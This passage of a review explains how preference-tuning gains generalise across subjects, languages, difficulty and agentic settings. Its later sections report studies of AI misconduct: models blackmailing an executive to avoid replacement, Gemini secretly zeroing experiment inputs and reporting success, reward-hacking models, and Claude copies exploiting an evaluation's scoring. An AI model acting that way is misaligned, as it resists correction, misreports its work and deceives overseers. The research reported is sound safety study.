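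### Theories that allow feedback to generalise

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (January 2026), Li, Yi and colleagues assume that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of features, with the same weights for every prompt. Clarity, for example, would count as much in an answer about law as in one about cooking. They also assume that the training prompts cover nearly all the features that will appear in later prompts, and that the uncovered remainder shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts.

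Under these assumptions, the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many prompts halve it. This doesn't directly conflict with the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found, because their result concerns the gain over the starting model, while this one concerns the remaining distance to a fixed optimum. But if features are shared, the policy can approach the best possible answer to a new prompt even when nobody has judged any answers to it, whereas if every answer is independent, the policy can improve only by using answers that somebody has judged.

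The result by Li and colleagues applies less to human feedback than it seems to, because it assumes the true reward for every answer is known and so leaves out the reward model's errors, which cause over-optimisation. To match the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate with the usual method of updating on one prompt at a time, the proof also requires about $n^4$ training steps, or a trillion for 1,000 prompts. The researchers tested the theory only in small simulations that satisfied its assumptions. They warn that relying on it in safety-critical work could lead people to underestimate errors, since real preferences may not be weighted sums.

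#### Errors that grow with distance

The February paper by Tang, Chen and He deals with the part that Li and colleagues leave out. It asks how wrong the reward model can be, on average, about the tuned policy's answers, given how wrong it is about answers like those in its training data. The limit is a simple product:

$$\text{average error on new answers} \le C \times \text{typical error on training answers}$$

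The typical error is the root-mean-square error, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The multiplier $C$ measures how much more often the new prompts and answers occur than in the training data. It is 1 when their frequencies have not changed, and at most the product of one factor for the prompts and another for the answers.

Suppose 1% of the labelled prompts were medical, but half of the finished system's users ask medical questions. The prompt factor is then

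$$\sqrt{0.01\times 50^2 + 0.99\times 0.505^2} \approx 5.0$$

A result in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) implies that the answer factor for best-of-n is at most $n/\sqrt{2n-1}$, or about 2.9 for 16 answers. Together, the two changes can multiply the error by up to about 14. A reward model with a typical error of 0.05 in training could then be off by as much as 0.72 on average, which is most of the scale.

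The guarantee weakens quickly as the policy changes. In the maths example, the solution's probability rose from 0.1% to 52%. The KL divergence was only 2.9 nats, but the answer factor is about 16.6. With a typical error of just 0.06, the guarantee would allow an average error of 1, which would make it worthless. If no labelled prompt was medical, $C$ is infinite.

These are worst cases, and actual errors may be much smaller. Developers also can't calculate the limit, because they can't determine the reward model's true error from comparisons. The limit is useful in practice because it separates the two causes. Developers need labels on neglected subjects if the prompt factor is large, and labels on the current policy's answers if the answer factor is large. Generating more answers to the same few prompts doesn't fix either problem.

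Raheja and Pochhi report a related result by Song and colleagues. Methods that learn only from recorded comparisons, such as ordinary DPO, need data covering the answers of every policy they might consider, whereas methods that generate new answers during training need data covering only the best policy's answers. This may help explain the advantage that Tang, Guo and colleagues measured for training on newly generated answers.

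### Which assumption fits which task

The assumption that the same features matter across subjects works best for tone, layout and following instructions. A reader who dislikes padding in a recipe will probably dislike it in a legal summary, so a modest number of comparisons can improve answers on many subjects. Reward models lost a modest amount of accuracy on new prompts of a familiar kind, which fits this view. The assumption is less safe when a feature is good in one setting and bad in another, such as compliance, which is bad when a user asks for something harmful.

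Treating answers as independent works better for isolated facts. Knowing that two particular drugs are dangerous together is little help in judging another pair. For such questions, more comparisons of general quality would add little, and developers would do better to label the specific cases that matter or have the system look them up. Most real answers depend on both general skills and isolated facts. For example, a model can use what it learned from other subjects to write a clear medical answer, but still give the wrong dose because nobody checked that particular one.

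The bound that separates prompts from answers is useful to a developer who knows how users' prompts will differ from the labelled data. For example, a hospital adopting a general chatbot can estimate how much more often its staff will ask about medicine. If the labelled data contains nothing on a subject, the bound gives no assurance about it, and the hospital has to rely on shared features or its own test.

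None of these approaches rules out large gains on problems where correct answers are rare. In the maths example, the average score rose by 16.5 of the starting model's standard deviations at 2.9 nats. The formula by Aouad and colleagues would allow only 2.4, because it assumes that quality follows a normal distribution, in which no answer stands so far above the rest. Proofs and programs often have this all-or-nothing character. The gain depends on rewarding only correct solutions, which is easier with a proof checker than with a model of human preferences.

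## New subjects, new languages and harder tasks

Researchers cannot tell from theory how far the gains from preference tuning extend, so they have to test tuned models on tasks that differ from the ones people judged. These tasks may cover another subject, use another language, or be harder than anything in the training data. Early tests were encouraging, but few separated the effect of human feedback from what the base model could already do.

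### From Reddit posts to news articles

In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using comparisons from about 80 contractors. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that people rated the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way above those of a 12-billion-parameter model that had only imitated human summaries.

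The researchers then had the same models, without further training, summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The articles were more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and in a very different style. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. After a correction for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries scored higher than the human-written reference summaries.

This was good early evidence that the training could carry over to new subjects, since all the human judgements and reinforcement learning had used Reddit posts. But the models' initial training had included news articles, and OpenAI considers the Reddit task significantly harder than the news one. People could also have written better reference summaries.

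Without the correction for length, the news summaries were not quite as good as the references. On Reddit, labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write the longest ones allowed. They may have kept to that length on news articles, which needed longer summaries.

### French stories and questions about socks

Responding in French was a bigger change for InstructGPT, because over 96% of its training data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It wrote the story in French, while GPT-3 responded to the same prompt with three more requests for stories.

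The researchers picked prompts to illustrate this behaviour but didn't pick among the answers, and they didn't measure how often it occurred. GPT-3 could also do these tasks with more careful prompting, so preference tuning may mainly have made an existing ability easier to use. InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. Labellers usually skipped tasks requiring expertise they lacked, but sometimes used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak.

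InstructGPT's final version scored below GPT-3 on a translation test, even though the researchers had added ordinary text prediction to its training to limit such losses. This doesn't contradict the finding about following instructions in French, because translating a sentence is a narrower skill. A better test of whether the tuning carries over to other languages would collect comparisons only in English, then have native speakers of other languages judge the model's answers from before and after tuning. Checking the reward model's accuracy in those languages would not be enough, because a policy can keep replying in English even if the reward model scores French answers accurately.

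InstructGPT could also fail on unusual questions in plain English. When Ouyang and colleagues asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including one it attributed to "some experts". They suspect that too few training prompts contained false assumptions. They also asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The pumpkin would probably explode, but InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities.

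The second failure may have occurred because labellers were instructed to reward humility about what the model knew. That preference makes sense for uncertain questions, but it seems to have carried over to one with a fairly clear answer. Training on feedback can therefore spread unwanted behaviour to new tasks as well as useful behaviour.

The same study suggests that the relevance of training data can matter more than the amount. The researchers fine-tuned one version of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, both public collections of language tasks. On customers' prompts, both versions did worse than the SFT model, which had learned from about 13,000 prompts. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

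Public datasets tend to contain tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while about 57% were for open-ended writing or ideas. Training a model on many tasks did not necessarily prepare it for the ones its users cared about.

### Measuring the generalisation gap

Almost all early work on RLHF tested models on the same kind of input they had trained on. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, also tested them on unfamiliar inputs. They compared SFT alone, RLHF on top of SFT, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the base model.

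For summarisation, they trained on the OpenAI data, which had about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and 64,000 comparisons. The familiar test used other Reddit posts, and the unfamiliar one used CNN and Daily Mail articles. For instruction following, they used models that an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, had trained in much the same way, also with human comparisons. The familiar test used new instructions generated in the same way as the training set.

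Two unfamiliar tests measured instruction following. AlpacaEval draws on several public collections of instructions and conversations. Sequential Instructions, which the researchers built, contains requests with several linked steps. In one request, the model must sort five emotions into two categories and then explain each choice.

GPT-4 judged the answers in place of people. It compared each one with a reference answer, and a model's score was the share of comparisons its answers won.

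RLHF beat SFT on every test, familiar and unfamiliar. But the two methods had similar generalisation gaps from Reddit to news and from AlpacaFarm's instructions to AlpacaEval. RLHF lost much less than SFT only on Sequential Instructions, the hardest change. Direct comparisons between the two models' answers were slightly more favourable to RLHF, whose win rate against SFT rose by about 3.5 points from the familiar instructions to AlpacaEval.

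These results are stronger evidence that gains from RLHF carry over to new tasks than that RLHF makes a model more adaptable, a claim that depends mostly on a single test. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers, which could help on requests with several parts, and which GPT-4 may favor whether or not the extra text is useful.

#### Where the performance was lost

The best-of-16 results suggest that the drop in performance on news came from the model writing the summaries. If the reward model had become much worse at choosing between summaries, best-of-16 should have dropped more than SFT, but the two had the same generalisation gap.

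The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% on Reddit comparisons to 71.6% on news comparisons. People also agreed with one another less often about news, about 66% of the time compared with 70% for Reddit. If labellers make independent errors, as assumed earlier, the reward model matched their shared judgement about 91% of the time on Reddit and 88% on news. Kirk and colleagues think the reward model may not have become any worse.

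A small human evaluation makes the news result less certain. For each of the two summarisation tests, two people judged 25 summaries from each model against the references.

| Test and model | Wins according to GPT-4 | Wins according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, SFT | 40% | 40% |
| Reddit, RLHF | 40% | 48% |
| News, SFT | 8% | 30% |
| News, RLHF | 24% | 30% |

People saw no difference between the SFT and RLHF models on news, while GPT-4 preferred RLHF. By the human figures, SFT had the smaller generalisation gap, at 10 points compared with 18 for RLHF. With only 25 articles, any of these percentages could easily be off by 15 points, so the check can't overturn the main result, but it does show that RLHF's advantage on news depends heavily on GPT-4's judgement.

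Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, an older family of models, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained on short posts and tested on long ones, and split the data in a similar way by sentiment and by Reddit forum. A separate reward model scored the results. At the largest size, RLHF again beat SFT on unfamiliar posts, and its generalisation gap shrank more clearly as the models grew. This is some evidence that RLHF generalises better than results from small models suggest, though these shifts were milder than switching from Reddit posts to news articles.

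The paper mentions two possible reasons for RLHF's advantage on harder changes. One is that in reinforcement learning the policy trains on its own answers, including odd ones that no demonstrator would write, so it learns how to continue after an unusual start. The other, which Goldberg proposed in 2023, is that imitation can train a model to state things it has no basis for, which may lead it to make things up on new questions too. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

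#### Less varied answers

The improvement in quality came with a large loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues had each summarisation model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, then measured how much the summaries differed in wording and meaning. RLHF's summaries varied much less than SFT's on both measures. A third measure, which counted contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference for the LLaMA models.

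For the OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters, the score for varied wording was 0.79 after SFT and 0.07 after RLHF, so a user who disliked the first summary would have gained little by asking for another.

Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike, though this effect was much smaller. Best-of-16 sampling did not cause the same loss of variety across posts, so the reward model's preferences can't fully explain it. The researchers found no meaningful loss of variety in the instruction-following models, but their measures were designed for short texts and may have missed it.

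Kirk and colleagues tried four settings of the KL penalty, from 0.01 to 1, and higher penalties generally made the summaries both worse and less varied. In theory, a stronger penalty should preserve variety, since a strong enough one would return the policy to the starting model. Kirk and colleagues have no explanation for the result, but it suggests that the trained policy was far from the ideal one in the formula.

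### Whether reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation

The result on Sequential Instructions fits a broader claim that models learn general rules through reinforcement learning but memorise examples when trained by imitation. The best-known case for this claim is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which used rewards from an automatic checker, not from human preferences.

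Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model that handles both text and images, was trained on two tasks. In a card game, it had to combine the values of four cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, it learned to give directions such as "north" in training, but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

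| Task under the new rule | Starting score | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are for single steps, not whole routes. Reinforcement learning improved all four scores, while SFT lowered them. Reinforcement learning also did better than SFT when the cards changed from black suits to red ones. But it worked only after some SFT had taught the model the required format. The model also received written feedback from the checker and could revise its answers.

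The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is suspiciously large, because a model that had only failed to learn a general rule should have stayed near its starting score. The model more likely kept answering with compass points, whatever the prompt required.

#### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and again used automatic rewards for the reinforcement learning.

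In one Sokoban test, the prompt told the model to replace "up", "down", "left" and "right" with numbers, but the scoring program accepted only the original words, so a model that followed the prompt would fail. After ordinary SFT, Qwen succeeded 93% of the time, almost as often as on the familiar version. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore an instruction that never changed during training.

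The remedy was to change the instruction. The researchers gave the four moves random names in each training example and stated the names in the prompt. In a separate change, they replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. These are Qwen's success rates on Sokoban, with the lowest and highest of three tests in each of the last two columns:

| Training | Familiar puzzles | New names for the moves | Harder puzzles |
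|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19–64% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 84–92% | 9–53% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28–57% |
| SFT, both changes | 100% | 97–100% | 40–74% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55–76% | 10–36% |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with new names but did not help on larger boards or with more boxes. Worked reasoning helped on most of the harder puzzles. SFT with both changes beat reinforcement learning on almost every test of both tasks. The exception was the card game with five cards, where Llama succeeded 37% of the time after reinforcement learning and 23% after the best SFT. Holding the SFT model closer to its starting point helped less than varied prompts did.

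This is convincing evidence that much of the earlier failure came from the training data. It is weaker evidence that imitation can replace reinforcement learning, because the worked reasoning came from a model that had gone through reinforcement learning on each task. The researchers had that model write 16 solutions to each problem and kept the correct ones.

The comparison also put reinforcement learning at a disadvantage. None of the reported runs combined it with varied prompts. On Sokoban, the reward depended on matching an expert's next move rather than solving the puzzle, and Llama reached only 43% even on familiar puzzles.

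#### How much data imitation needs

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later looked more closely at the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on maths and on twelve other tasks, in areas such as science and planning. Reinforcement learning with machine-checked answers raised its average score from 42.7 to 50.9 in maths and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the other tasks.

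SFT on one correct solution per problem improved maths about as much but did worse on the other tasks. Solutions from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning worked better than those from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. A mixture with 70% from the first model and 30% from Qwen3-14B worked best.

The amount of data mattered even more. Reinforcement learning had produced eight attempts at each problem, while SFT was trained on only one solution. When Hou and colleagues matched the number of correct attempts, using about 39,000 examples, SFT came close to reinforcement learning on the other tasks. With about 138,000 examples, including roughly 98,000 with wrong final answers, SFT matched reinforcement learning. A mixture of sources at this scale did better still.

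Wrong solutions may have helped because they often contain sound steps. Larger datasets also included more of the rare solution methods. The researchers had a language model label the methods in each solution, which gave 138 methods in all. Models that had seen more of the rare methods used them more often on the other tasks and answered more questions correctly with them. This fits their explanation, but the datasets also differed in size, so it doesn't prove that the rare methods caused the improvement.

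Some of what these tests count as generalisation may just be answering in a form that the scoring program accepts. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model scored 45.7% after reinforcement learning but 1.1% after SFT on solutions from Qwen3-14B. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the SFT model was probably failing to give its answers in an accepted form.

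Results on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, were also uneven. The score was 40.1% before training and 43.6% after reinforcement learning, but after SFT on single solutions it ranged from 28.2% to 53.8%, depending on the source of the solutions. Maths training can evidently help or harm performance in another language, and the effect was less predictable with SFT here.

The dispute therefore seems to be more about where varied training examples come from than about memorising. Reinforcement learning generates many different attempts during training, while for SFT somebody has to collect them. Paying human experts to write 138,000 worked solutions would be very expensive, so reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage.

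It is unclear how much of this applies to RLHF. An automatic arithmetic checker is as reliable on unusual solutions as on common ones, so the model can learn safely from rare methods. A reward model, by contrast, may score an unusual answer too highly, and training would then reinforce the error. Kirk and colleagues, whose evidence bears more directly on human preferences, found a clear advantage in adaptability on only one test.

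### From easy tasks to hard ones

People can judge easy work more reliably than hard work. If training on easy cases also improved performance on hard ones, human feedback could help with tasks that nobody can judge well. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, describe conflicting results from earlier studies. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Pikus and colleagues (2025) found that training on the hardest examples worked best.

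In the result most relevant to RLHF, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that models that imitated solutions to easy problems did not necessarily improve on hard ones, but reward models trained on easy problems could still judge answers to hard ones. Reinforcement learning on easy tasks alone could outperform training on easy and hard tasks together. This makes sense if judging a solution is easier than producing one, since an algebra mistake looks much the same in a short solution as in a long one.

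Kordi and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came partly from relying on people's judgments of difficulty. They instead estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions, using a method from school testing. The method uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the scores of two answers. It estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so a question counts as hard if even strong models often miss it.

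Measures of how hard people find a question, such as its school grade, length and expert rating, mostly predicted these estimates poorly. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with estimated difficulty on one set of maths problems and −0.08 on another. Questions that people find easy may therefore vary widely in difficulty for the model. If a developer collects judgements only on those questions, generalisation from easy to hard could look better than it is.

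The researchers then sorted each set of questions into ten equal groups by difficulty. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the difference grew. When the difference was large, the trained model sometimes did worse than it had before training. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not give consistent gains across the whole range.

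All of this training was SFT, so it does not contradict the finding by Sun and colleagues about reward models. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) suggests that the training method matters. It trained Qwen models on 802 fairly simple planning problems, and every method except plain SFT improved performance on harder ones. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem, worked best.

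The same paper found that changing a problem's representation was much harder to handle, even when the problem itself stayed the same. The benefit was then almost zero or even negative. Training in two stages with different data did produce significant transfer. A longer problem in a familiar form may be closer to the training data than an equally simple one in a new form.

Training on problems of mixed difficulty seems safer than choosing one level. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. Training only on school arithmetic or only on very hard maths could work, but it generally produced worse models than training on a varied set. Because the feedback came from a teacher model, the result is better evidence about choosing problems than about human judges.

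### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Even a good mix of tasks doesn't help if the model becomes more capable than the people who judge it. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem by replacing the human with a weak language model. They trained a stronger model on the weak model's labels and tested whether it could outperform the weak model.

A student model can become more accurate than its teacher when the teacher's mistakes have no pattern. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 pairs of answers and gets 200 wrong at random. The student can't find a simple rule that reproduces those 200 mistakes, so it may learn the rule behind the 800 correct labels and end up more than 80% accurate. If all 200 mistakes come from preferring the longer answer, the student can learn that preference too and stay at 80%.

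Researchers usually report the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{strong model's full score} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

The share of the gap recovered is 0 if the student is no better than its teacher and 1 if it performs as well as it can. If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a student at 70% has recovered half the gap.

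Stopping the training early can keep the student from copying its teacher's mistakes. Training the student first on unlabelled text about the task also helps. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a theory that fits both findings, in which the teacher's weak labels mainly draw out a feature that the strong student already has.

In that theory, the student surpasses its teacher by learning the task while keeping knowledge of other tasks that the teacher never had. This is a more modest achievement than outperforming the teacher on the task itself. The theory also implies that weak supervision would help little with an ability the student lacks.

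The highest recent figure, 97%, has an important limitation. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported an experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. Copies of Claude then worked for five more days, a total of 800 hours across all copies, and recovered 97%. In the example above, those shares would put the student at 64.6% and 79.4%.

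The work cost about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 shared a forum and could send their results to an evaluation server. The server gave them a reliable score for each method they tried, which a person supervising a more capable model would not have. With enough attempts, the copies could find a method that suited this dataset and these two models but not others.

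Anthropic's technical account reports that the copies also exploited the scoring in ways the researchers had not expected. It concludes that the main difficulty is now designing tests that automated researchers can work towards without overfitting to them. According to The Decoder, the gains disappeared in production.

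## From conversation to autonomous action

Most of the tests on new subjects, languages and harder problems used the same format as the original feedback, in which a model reads a prompt and writes an answer. An AI agent instead receives a goal, uses tools such as an email account or a computer's files, sees the results and chooses its next action, often with nobody reading each step. Developers first applied RLHF to conversation and now offer the same models as agents, so it matters how much of the good behaviour learned in conversation carries over.

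### Why acting differs from answering

InstructGPT's labellers could read a whole answer before judging it, and the judges of the backflipping robot watched clips of a second or two. An agent's run can be far too long for a person to review in full. In cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, single runs took about 10 to 34 hours.

Rare mistakes matter more when an agent takes many steps. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 chat answers. Most users would never see one. If an agent has the same error rate per action, takes 1,000 actions per task, and its mistakes are independent, it will make at least one serious mistake in about 63% of its tasks ($1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$).

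The agent's actions also create the situations it faces next. If it deletes the wrong file, every later step starts from a state that may be unlike anything in the feedback. Training changes only the answers in a single exchange, because the prompt comes from a user. Over a long task, training also changes the policy's later inputs, so prompt shift and response shift each add to the other.

A judge may also be unable to tell from the text that harm was done. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated research lab where Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, secretly replaced the key inputs with zeros, and then reported that the run had completed successfully. A judge comparing final reports would probably have approved of this report.

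At first, developers had little feedback on autonomous work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the environments Anthropic used to train Claude 4 to be harmless were conversations without tools. When a model trained this way acts well as an agent, it must be drawing on patterns it learned elsewhere.

### Good conduct in chat, misconduct at work

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent had instructions to serve American interests. It then read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that day with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. The researchers wrote the emails so that honest ways of stopping the replacement seemed unlikely to work.

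Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. With both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals removed, no model misbehaved. These models would normally refuse harmful requests. The scenario was designed to leave no good way out, so the rates are weak evidence about behavior in ordinary office work, but they do show that refusing a user's harmful request is a different skill from not initiating harm.

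The comparison can't show what the preference training contributed, because the 16 models differed in many other ways. A later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), addressed this more directly by deliberately training a model in a setting where it would learn to cheat. The model began to misbehave in other ways too. After RLHF on chat-like prompts, it behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic ones. More varied RLHF prompts helped. Because the model was meant to misbehave, the study is evidence of what chat feedback can fail to repair, but not of how often ordinary models misbehave.

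### Teaching reasons through conversation

Kutasov and colleagues looked for the cause of the blackmail and a fix that would work beyond the scenarios in which they had already found it. They considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good conduct might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or another part of the training, such as capabilities training, might have produced it. The third possibility was that the training in good conduct might have been incomplete, leaving the model to rely on what it had learned from its initial training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

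The evidence favours the gap, because reinforcement learning improved the behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the first two explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so part of its good conduct may have been tied to the Claude character. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites separate evidence that language models tend to revert to patterns from their initial training.

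The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They measured how often it misbehaved in three agentic tests, where it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic had trained the model before publishing the blackmail scenario, so its training data could not have described that test.

| Added training | Text, in tokens (word fragments) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
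|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Safe actions in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first dataset contained about 10,000 transcripts in which the model faced a dilemma much like those in the tests and declined to do wrong. For the second, the model wrote its answers under extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. These instructions were removed before training so that the model would learn to reason that way unprompted. The actions were equally good in both datasets, but the answers in the second gave more attention to the reasons for them. Cutting the datasets to the same 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number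 of examples doesn't explain the difference.

The poor result for safe actions alone is not very surprising. The untrained model already behaved well 78% of the time, and the safe-action set consisted of ordinary answers filtered for good behaviour, so much of it repeated what the model would have done anyway.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF, which worked even worse. They think this model, like Claude, was bad at recognising good behaviour in such settings. Reward models have the same problem with other unfamiliar answers, and here it would have undermined an attempt to extend RLHF to agents simply by running it on agentic prompts.

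#### Advice that changed behaviour

The smallest set worked as well as the largest, although it contained only conversations in which a person, not the AI, faced the dilemma. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Attacks now move faster than the approval process, but an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude suggests letting the defences take small, reversible measures quickly and automatically, while requiring human approval for larger ones. It leaves the exact threshold to the people responsible.

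The model trained on the advice data also did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas close to the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but did not improve the audit results much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who trains a model on dilemmas like those in the tests may mostly lose the ability to detect its misbehaviour.

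The most informative control left out the last step in preparing the advice. In that step, Claude rewrote each reply while looking at the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without the step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, compared with about 1% with it. Leaving out a different step, which improved the users' prompts, raised the rate only to 2%, which was within the margin of error. The range of situations was the same with or without the rewritten replies, so it can't account for the difference. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the advice taught ethical reasoning as well as right answers. But the rewriting could also have changed what Claude advised, and the control doesn't separate the effect of better reasons from that of better decisions.

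The advice was also more similar to the tests than its form suggests. The researchers generated the scenarios by describing the behaviour that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its interests, and asking for relevant principles. Users in the resulting conversations could often get what they wanted by breaking norms or escaping oversight. It is impressive that the model applied a principle from giving advice to its own actions, but the data had already covered that principle.

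Almost no human judgement went directly into this. Claude wrote the prompts and replies, while people supplied the constitution and the description of the problem. The study is good evidence that what a model learns from chat can carry over to agentic work. It is weaker evidence for RLHF, though the researchers say they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects.

#### Documents, stories and unused tools

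Kutasov and colleagues tried two other approaches. In the first, they trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well, before any chat training. A large, carefully made set of these texts reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. Documents taught the constitution's contents better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers.

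The other approach added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to simple chat environments for reinforcement learning, while keeping each user's request the same. The tools were never useful for the task, yet misbehaviour in the agentic tests fell somewhat faster during training. Good conduct seems to have failed to transfer partly because of superficial differences, such as the absence of a list of tools at the top of the prompt.

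Reinforcement learning results from OpenAI suggest the same. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. The scenarios both taught traits and covered a wider range of situations, so either could explain why the training transferred.

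### Rules that a model knows but doesn't follow

The strongest evidence against relying on stated principles comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), in which models assigned crews to trading runs at a fictional shipping office. The models could follow a charter that shared out work by fixed rules or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents describing dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

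When the two conflicted in testing, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, so the documents had determined a choice that the examples left open. But replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew lowered the figure to 13%. The altered model could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as readily as before. Baines and colleagues compare this with a model that Qi and colleagues trained to seek reward, which took destructive actions but looked normal in chat tests.

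In another experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. All the models learned those five. Training on the documents raised compliance with the other two, which appeared only in the documents, from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Removing worked examples of those two clauses from the documents reduced the gain. In a second setting, an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning continued.

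The documents had less effect when reinforcement learning replaced imitation. The version that did not reason before answering chose the charter's crew only 8 percentage points more often than a model without the documents, compared with 34 points after imitation. A version that did reason sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheap crew.

These models made single decisions and did not act as agents, and most results come from one training run each. The documents also mainly described rules. A charter clause that ranks crews by registry number gives little reason to extend it to a new case, whereas the advice data explained why one course was better than another. The experiment was a fair test of whether describing a rule can replace demonstrating it, and found that it mostly cannot.

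OpenAI's research is also less encouraging than Anthropic's about how long such lessons last. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of similar documents tended to disappear during later training on reasoning, with no clear benefit on realistic chat and agentic tests. The effects of Anthropic's documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but in environments chosen to target harmlessness, which is an easier test than months of training on code.

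### Agents in 2026

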